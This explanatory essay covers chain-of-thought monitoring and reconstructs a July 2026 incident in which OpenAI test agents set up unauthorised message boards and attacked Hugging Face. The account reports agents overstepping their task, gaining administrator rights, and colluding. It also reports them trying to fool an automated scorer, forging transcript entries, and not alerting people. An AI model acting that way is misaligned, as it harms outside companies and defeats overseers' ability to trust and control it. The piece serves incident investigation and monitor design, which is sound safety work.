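METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that chains of thought can serve as evidence, though it doesn't claim they are complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad. Most people can add 7 and 5 in their heads, but need paper to multiply 4,657 by 3,286. If a model likewise has to write down its intermediate steps on a hard problem, an auditor can read them.

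METR tested whether models' written reasoning reveals their use of clues, using questions the models could not answer without them. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Google's Gemini models in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025).

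Dhoot repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment with the 11 models described earlier. A simple hint stated the answer, while a complex one required a calculation. One complex hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

The models rarely followed complex hints without mentioning them. The largest increase over the rate with no hint was 5 percentage points, for Qwen3-32B. When models used such a hint, their reasoning generally showed the calculation. But they seldom followed complex hints at all, so there are few cases to examine. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment cannot show whether the models could not decode the hints or were less likely to follow them.

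What counts as too hard also depends on the model. Dhoot compared each model's accuracy when it reasoned in writing with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Some weaker models needed it even for short logic puzzles. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test for each model and version.

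When models could decode a hint without writing anything down, they failed to mention it in at most 30 per cent of the cases in which they followed it. This is encouraging, but the models did not need to write out the calculation in those cases, and training models to satisfy a monitor could make such disclosures less common. Even when a model needs to write down its steps, it could do so in a form that people cannot read.

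The scratchpad argument is strongest for long plans, so investigators can learn a lot from an AI agent's reasoning after an incident. It applies less well to the bank's refusal. The model may need to write out its reasoning to calculate the applicant's debts, but it can respond to the manager's note without any calculation. The written reasoning could then show every step of the arithmetic and still omit the reason for the refusal. To find that reason, the auditor has to remove the note and run the file again.

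## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: reconstructing what AI agents did

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. They were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Outside investigators could later read the reasoning of nearly all the agents involved but could not rerun most of them.

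The independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is a joint report by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August, but drew partly on the outside investigation, so its report is not fully independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and did not check its claims.

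### From a test to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents all installed software through the same internal server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes on this server and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

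The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag, so they could probably have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that an automated scorer would make this check, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Some searched for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents then using the board had joined an attack on the company. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

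### Evidence and access

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and full written reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

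The accounts also differ on the period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary published a day later, gives it as 7 to 13 July. The full report dates its start to 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator rights over the software server. Agents were already using an earlier board by then, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

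OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. The NTSB did not need Uber's permission to publish its findings on the Tempe crash. METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand the transcripts, but OpenAI supplied more data when they pointed out gaps.

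### Finding the missing transcripts

OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

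OpenAI then supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board, 1,196 in all. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because one unmatched message in 100 is compatible with a true unmatched share of up to about 4.7 per cent. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

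All these transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so the figure of 700 out of 1,200 does not measure how likely an agent working alone is to attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Nobody knows how many of the other agents OpenAI launched would have done the same.

### Records that the agents tried to alter

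At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries, in which an agent appears to run one command while the computer runs another or returns a made-up result. Agents had developed this technique to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small tests of it, but they might have missed a more careful forgery.

The copy of the board could also be incomplete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that stored the board. Wijk and colleagues consider deletion unlikely, because they saw only failed attempts and the agents had little reason to delete messages. The investigators could have checked for deletions if OpenAI had regularly deposited a hash of the board with an outside party. OpenAI erased the messages on the earlier board when it replaced the server on 6 July.

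The agents also had trouble telling who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent mistakenly posted under another's name. Agents then started signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature proves that the holder of a key wrote a message only if someone checks it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

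### AI readers for AI transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had other AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a person. The investigators then read a selection of the passages the agents found. The figure of 700 participants comes from one of these searches.

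The AI readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a harmless description, the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

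GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They could have reduced this risk by having people and a model from another developer label the same random sample, then reporting how often the labels differed.

The order of events is also uncertain in places. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two discoveries and make the wrong agent look like the originator.

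### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, and not by a wish to steal answers. An AI reader labelled the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
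| Task solutions, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had an average of 3.7 reasons each, so the figure of 97 does not show that the scorer was the main reason. When the AI reader had to choose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two reasons are often hard to separate. An agent might want another agent's transcript for the solution it contains or to see how the scorer reacted.

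The agents' actions before the attack are better evidence. They could already calculate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have helped them little. Most of their joint work had gone into making a false success look genuine. One leading agent, PHASEONE[big], asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the ExploitGym programs. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped running.

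The agents may also have joined because others told them to. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. Others may have joined because they saw their peers doing it. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The labels could miss such influences because they rely on stated reasons, which can leave out what changed a model's behaviour.

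The agents do not seem to have mistaken the attack for part of the test. They often wrote that it was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

### Reruns that could separate the explanations

An auditor could put new agents on a similar board, with a simulated Hugging Face, and change one condition at a time:

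| Change | What it would show if the attacks mostly stopped |
|---|---|
| Tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag | They attacked because they expected a stricter check |
| Give them the scorer's code but no solutions | They wanted information about the scorer more than answers |
| Give them only tasks that they can solve | Impossible tasks led them to attack |
| Remove assignments and calls to join from the board | Other agents' messages drew them in |

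The first change would test METR's explanation most directly. Agents that already had the flag and knew it was enough would have no reason to study the scorer. If they attacked anyway, something else must have contributed.

But OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, and says that even its own researchers cannot use it. An auditor could run the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the attackers and might behave differently.

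The auditor would also need many boards, because agents on the same board influence one another. 700 attackers on one board are closer to a single observation than to 700 independent ones. Suppose agents attack on eight of ten boards under the original conditions, and on three of ten when they know how the scorer works. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so even 20 boards would leave some doubt.

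It would take fewer resources to restart one agent just before it joined and change a single message it had read. This would show how the message affected that agent, but not how the others would have responded to its new behaviour. A replay of a car crash has the same limitation when the other road users stay on their recorded paths.

### Removing one agent may change nothing

Suppose two agents, A and B, each post the same stolen password, and a third agent uses it to break into a company. Either message alone would have been enough for the third agent to break in.

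| Who posts the password | Does the break-in happen? |
|---|---|
| A and B | Yes |
| Only A | Yes |
| Only B | Yes |
| Neither | No |

If an auditor removes only A or only B and reruns the episode, the break-in still happens. Testing one agent at a time would therefore show no effect from either, even though the break-in required a message from at least one of them. The auditor has to remove both to see their effect.

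The July incident probably contains such redundant causes. Some agents had begun leaving messages for others elsewhere about five hours before another agent started the main board. Without the main board, the rest might have gathered there instead. Agents also thought of personal mailboxes at least twice, apparently independently.

Shared messages make blame harder to assign because several agents can contribute to one decision. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work from PHASEONE[big], in some cases through other agents. The agents' output also varies between runs, so if an auditor removes one agent and the attack does not happen, the others may have made different choices by chance.

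Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a measure of responsibility that can handle redundant causes:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here *X* is a smallest set of actions that the auditor must change together to prevent the outcome. *W* is the set of other actions that the auditor must hold fixed for this to work, and the bars mean the number of actions in each set. In the password example, *X* contains both messages and *W* is empty, so A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2. If the break-in had needed both messages, removing either would have prevented it, and each agent would have a responsibility of 1.

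Shapley values divide a fixed total, so they would give each of two agents 1/2 whether each was sufficient on its own or both were necessary. The measure Du and Chen use can distinguish these situations because its values don't have to add up to 1.

With 700 interchangeable agents, each would have a responsibility of 1/700, which reflects the fact that no single agent was needed. This low figure does not mean that each agent did almost nothing wrong, so Du and Chen check separately whether each one broke a rule that applied to it. An agent can break a rule without affecting the outcome, or contribute to harm while following every rule.

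### Audita and its need for reruns

The Audita software implements this measure. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The software discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome, such as B's password if the third agent had already got in with A's. It then looks for the smallest sets of causes and reruns the episode without them to confirm the result.

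Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school math problems. The error in the table is the total difference between the responsibility values a method assigns and the correct ones.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and judges | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its check for broken rules | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
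| Audita | 0.159 |

In simulated accidents where either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident, Audita's error was 0, while changing one step at a time gave an error of 1. When an accident had no culprit, the language models named one every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

These results are less impressive than they look. Du and Chen calculated the correct values from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software works as intended. In the mathematics test, all of Audita's advantage over changing one step at a time came from its check for broken rules, which depends on which rules someone has written down. When Du and Chen changed only the rules, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

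To rerun a decision exactly, the auditor also needs the same model weights and random seeds, and must process requests one at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds numbers. The computing time doubles with each additional possible cause. Audita takes about a second to examine eight, so 30 would take about seven weeks, and an exhaustive search over 700 agents is impossible.

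Audita loses its advantage when it cannot rerun the system it is examining. The Who&When benchmark consists of 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents, and those runs cannot be repeated. A reduced version of Audita that only reads the log named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for three kinds of language-model judge. It found the right step in 32.1 per cent, compared with 25.5 to 33.7 per cent for the judges. Audita came last of the four at naming the agent, about 19 logs behind the best, although Du and Chen describe its performance as comparable. The Hugging Face investigators faced a similar limit because they had transcripts but not the main model.

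### Separating a cause from chance

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) examines what happens when an agent's later steps vary from run to run. Like the Audita paper, it is a recent preprint. It uses an invented agent with four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect on the outcome. Step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 acts on it. Step 4 copies step 2's value in 90 per cent of runs and produces the opposite value in the rest. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4.

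The auditor starts with a real run, has the agent choose again at one step, and compares the average new outcome with the original one. There are three ways to treat the later steps. The agent can make fresh random choices, it can reuse the random numbers from the original run, or the auditor can hold its later actions fixed. The last gives the "direct effect", which excludes any influence that passes through later steps. For a run in which steps 2 and 4 both produced a 1, the results are:

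| Step | Fresh random choices | Same random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random choices, the irrelevant first step looks as important as the retrieval, because rerunning from step 1 also changes the retrieval. Reusing the random numbers solves this problem but can hide a real cause. In the one run in ten where step 4 does the opposite of step 2, one of them is always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produces. The retrieval's measured effect is then zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Mahale concludes that a zero effect does not prove that a step did nothing.

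An operator who wants to allow such tests has to save the random numbers along with the agent's actions. The auditor also has to state which question the test answers. On this chain, Mahale compared the step with the largest effect, measured using the same random numbers, with the step chosen by Shah's existing method. Shah's method looks for the last step that still had a detectable effect, which is where the outcome became settled. The two steps differed in 52 of 60 runs.

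Mahale derived and tested these results on an invented chain, and has published a plan for an experiment on a live system but has not run it. The results show how the estimators can fail, but not how often they would fail with real agents.

### Delay before discovery

The agents' unauthorised communication went on for weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents are already using unauthorised message boards during training |
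| 26 June | An agent gains administrator rights over the software server |
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an outage |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests on a new server |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI copies the main board |

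An outage prompted OpenAI to open its security investigation nine days after the agent gained administrator rights. OpenAI then fixed the weakness that had given the agent those rights. But agents were communicating through the new server within about 20 hours of the first runs in the dataset. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents from other companies have also set up improvised boards in other incidents.

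OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking, because the test required it to hack. The investigators think these filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but they did not test this. A filter that blocks all hacking would make such a test pointless, so the developer needs a monitor that can distinguish hacking the assigned target from hacking anything else.

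OpenAI could have monitored the software server itself. The part that the agents used as a message board held about 18.8 million entries besides their messages, and fewer than 5 per cent of those entries looked like ordinary use. A program that compared new entries with normal software requests might have raised an alarm well before the attack.

A monitor could also read the agents' reasoning as they write it. In July the agents wrote openly about the board and the attack, and showed little interest in hiding their reasoning from the scorer. OpenAI could test such a monitor by feeding it the saved transcripts in order and noting when it first raised an alarm. OpenAI would also need transcripts from ordinary work to count false alarms. The monitor would be less reliable for a model that left its plans out of its reasoning. A check on the server's traffic does not depend on what the agents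 write.
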